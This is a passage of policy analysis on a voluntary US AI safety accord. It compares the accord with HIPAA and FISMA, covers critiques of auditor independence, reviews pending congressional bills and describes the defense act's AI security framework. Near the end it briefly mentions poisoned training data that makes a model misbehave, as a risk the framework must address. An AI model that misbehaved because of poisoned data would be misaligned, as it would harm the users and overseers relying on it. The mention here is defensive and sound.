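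A company could choose to include data handling. The accord's list of areas is open-ended, and the December statement refers to "critical areas" without defining them, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The standards due in January would be the obvious place to add it. Having the same auditor check retention settings and training sets would cost fairly little, and customers would learn much more from the result.

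### The accord beside HIPAA and FISMA

| | Accord | HIPAA | FISMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six companies that chose to sign | More than a million health organizations and their contractors | Federal agencies, and contractors that run systems for them |
| Written controls | Each company writes its own | Federal rules, many of them flexible | NIST baselines of 149 to 370 controls |
| Who may audit | An "independent external auditor or evaluator", with no stated qualifications | HHS; an organization's own staff may do its periodic evaluations | The agency's inspector general, or an outside auditor the inspector general hires |
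| Who sees the results | The board committee | HHS, which publishes results for the industry as a whole | The agency, OMB and Congress; the public sees many of the findings |
| Penalties | None | Up to $2,190,294 a year for violations of one provision | No fines on agencies, but pressure from Congress and OMB |

The accord does better than HIPAA on outside auditing. HIPAA does not require hospitals to hire an outside auditor, and federal audits reach very few of the organizations it covers. If the six companies keep their commitments, each will have an outside auditor by New Year.

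The accord covers suppliers much less well than HIPAA does. HIPAA's duties apply to the hospital, the developer and the cloud host as a patient's record passes between them. Anthropic signed the accord, but Amazon and Microsoft, which both run other developers' models for business customers, did not. A hospital that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock would therefore be relying partly on a company that did not sign.

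The lack of penalties matters more for the audits than for the December deadlines, which anyone can check. If a company has no auditor on January 1, reporters will ask why. But if an auditor finds a serious fault in February and the board committee does nothing, the public may never hear of it. FISMA's evaluations have some influence mainly because inspectors general publish them.

Incident reporting is also less settled than under HIPAA, which sets deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force told AI developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A developer that ignored the warning would risk angering the administration, but the accord sets no fine for failing to report an incident.

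### Who counts as an independent auditor

People who audit technology companies have sharply criticized the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. As an example of a conflict, she describes a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then evaluates them. Without these definitions, one developer could meet the commitment with a thorough examination and another with a favorable report on a narrow question.

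Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties, and an outside check on the quality of their work. She also wants reports to state what the assessor left out. She argues that neither technical testers nor traditional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. A new service from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the company AIUC is intended to combine both kinds of expertise by pairing a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

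In *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary, Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also calls for rules. He argues that a credible audit market would protect the public and keep auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't."

Both firms sell audits of this kind, and Desai's article says so. A rule requiring accreditation would bring customers to established firms and keep out some cheaper rivals, perhaps including small groups of AI researchers who understand the models better. But the two firms' self-interest doesn't make them wrong. The allegations against Delve show what buyers may get when they choose the cheapest certificate, and some of Desai's proposals, such as disclosing commercial ties, would restrict her own firm too.

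Accreditation is probably the least important item on her list. FedRAMP approves its assessors, but its reviewers could not get the evidence they wanted about Microsoft's government cloud. Even a highly qualified auditor can say very little about what is in the training data without access to it.

In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects more broadly that the accord leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company has the same freedom when it chooses the system boundary for a SOC 2 report, and developers would keep it even if every auditor were perfectly independent.

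### The case for starting voluntarily

The administration says it would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, a preference the vice president emphasized at the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

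The best argument for this approach is speed. The companies are due to have minimum standards about four months after signing. HHS's overhaul of the HIPAA Security Rule will take about two and a half years even if it finishes on time, and it covers familiar measures such as encryption. Nobody yet knows how to write a good legal standard for auditing a frontier AI developer. A year of voluntary audits could show what access auditors need, how long the work takes and which tests find real problems.

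The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A law based on tested practice would probably be better than one Congress wrote from scratch.

This will work, though, only if someone outside the companies sees the results. If six auditors each send a confidential report to a board committee, Congress will know little more in 2028 than it does now. Even a short public summary of each audit's scope, methods and main findings would help.

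The accord brings in outside auditors, an improvement on the self-assessments that failed the Defense Department, but each company will select and pay its own auditor.

### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June 2026. OpenAI published its own plan that week. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's main ideas as "reverse federalism", in which a federal law would adopt recent and pending state laws.

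The Obernolte-Trahan draft relies on independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that check developers. Supporters of the idea usually want the government to license these organizations. The approach resembles RAND's industry certification, but with public control over who may certify. The original version of a 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits.

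If a verifier approved a developer without looking at its logs, the government could revoke the verifier's license and stop it from approving anyone else. The protection from lawsuits is harder to judge. It would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient verifier. A user whose chats had leaked might also find it harder to sue a certified developer.

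Anthropic has circulated a different bill, which Politico published on October 16. The bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic would be subject to the law, so its views on evaluators deserve the same caution as the audit firms'.

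Without a license or some other test of evaluators' competence, the bill would have the same gap that Desai sees in the accord. A slow licensing process, however, might exclude academics who could start immediately.

Neither licensing nor the power to block a dangerous model would do much on its own to protect data. A developer that kept chats for years after users deleted them would not pose an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could not use its blocking power against that developer. Licensed verifiers would check data handling only if their standards covered it. To be useful to a hospital or an ordinary user, a bill would have to require verifiers to test developers' promises about how they use and delete data.

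The Anthropic bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording of this provision, which it called "not precise enough." The final wording could greatly affect privacy, because states such as Washington give people rights over their health data that federal law does not.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then must start again in the next one.

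### The defense act's security framework

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which Trump signed into law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The framework is meant for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department.

Congress listed risks the framework should address, including disloyal employees, tampering, theft, and suppliers who provide poisoned data (training data altered to make a model misbehave). The department is to build on NIST's guidance and its own existing program of contractor assessments, and to apply the strictest requirements to the most capable systems. Congress asked for a status report by June 16, 2026. The framework binds companies only once the department writes it into purchasing rules and contracts.

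The law covers model weights and the data used to develop a system, as well as the finished product, so it could apply to developers' training clusters. If a developer trained its military and consumer models on the same cluster, better security against theft would also help protect consumers' chats.

But the provision addresses security, so a contractor could meet every requirement against theft and tampering and still train on conversations that its consumers had asked it to delete.
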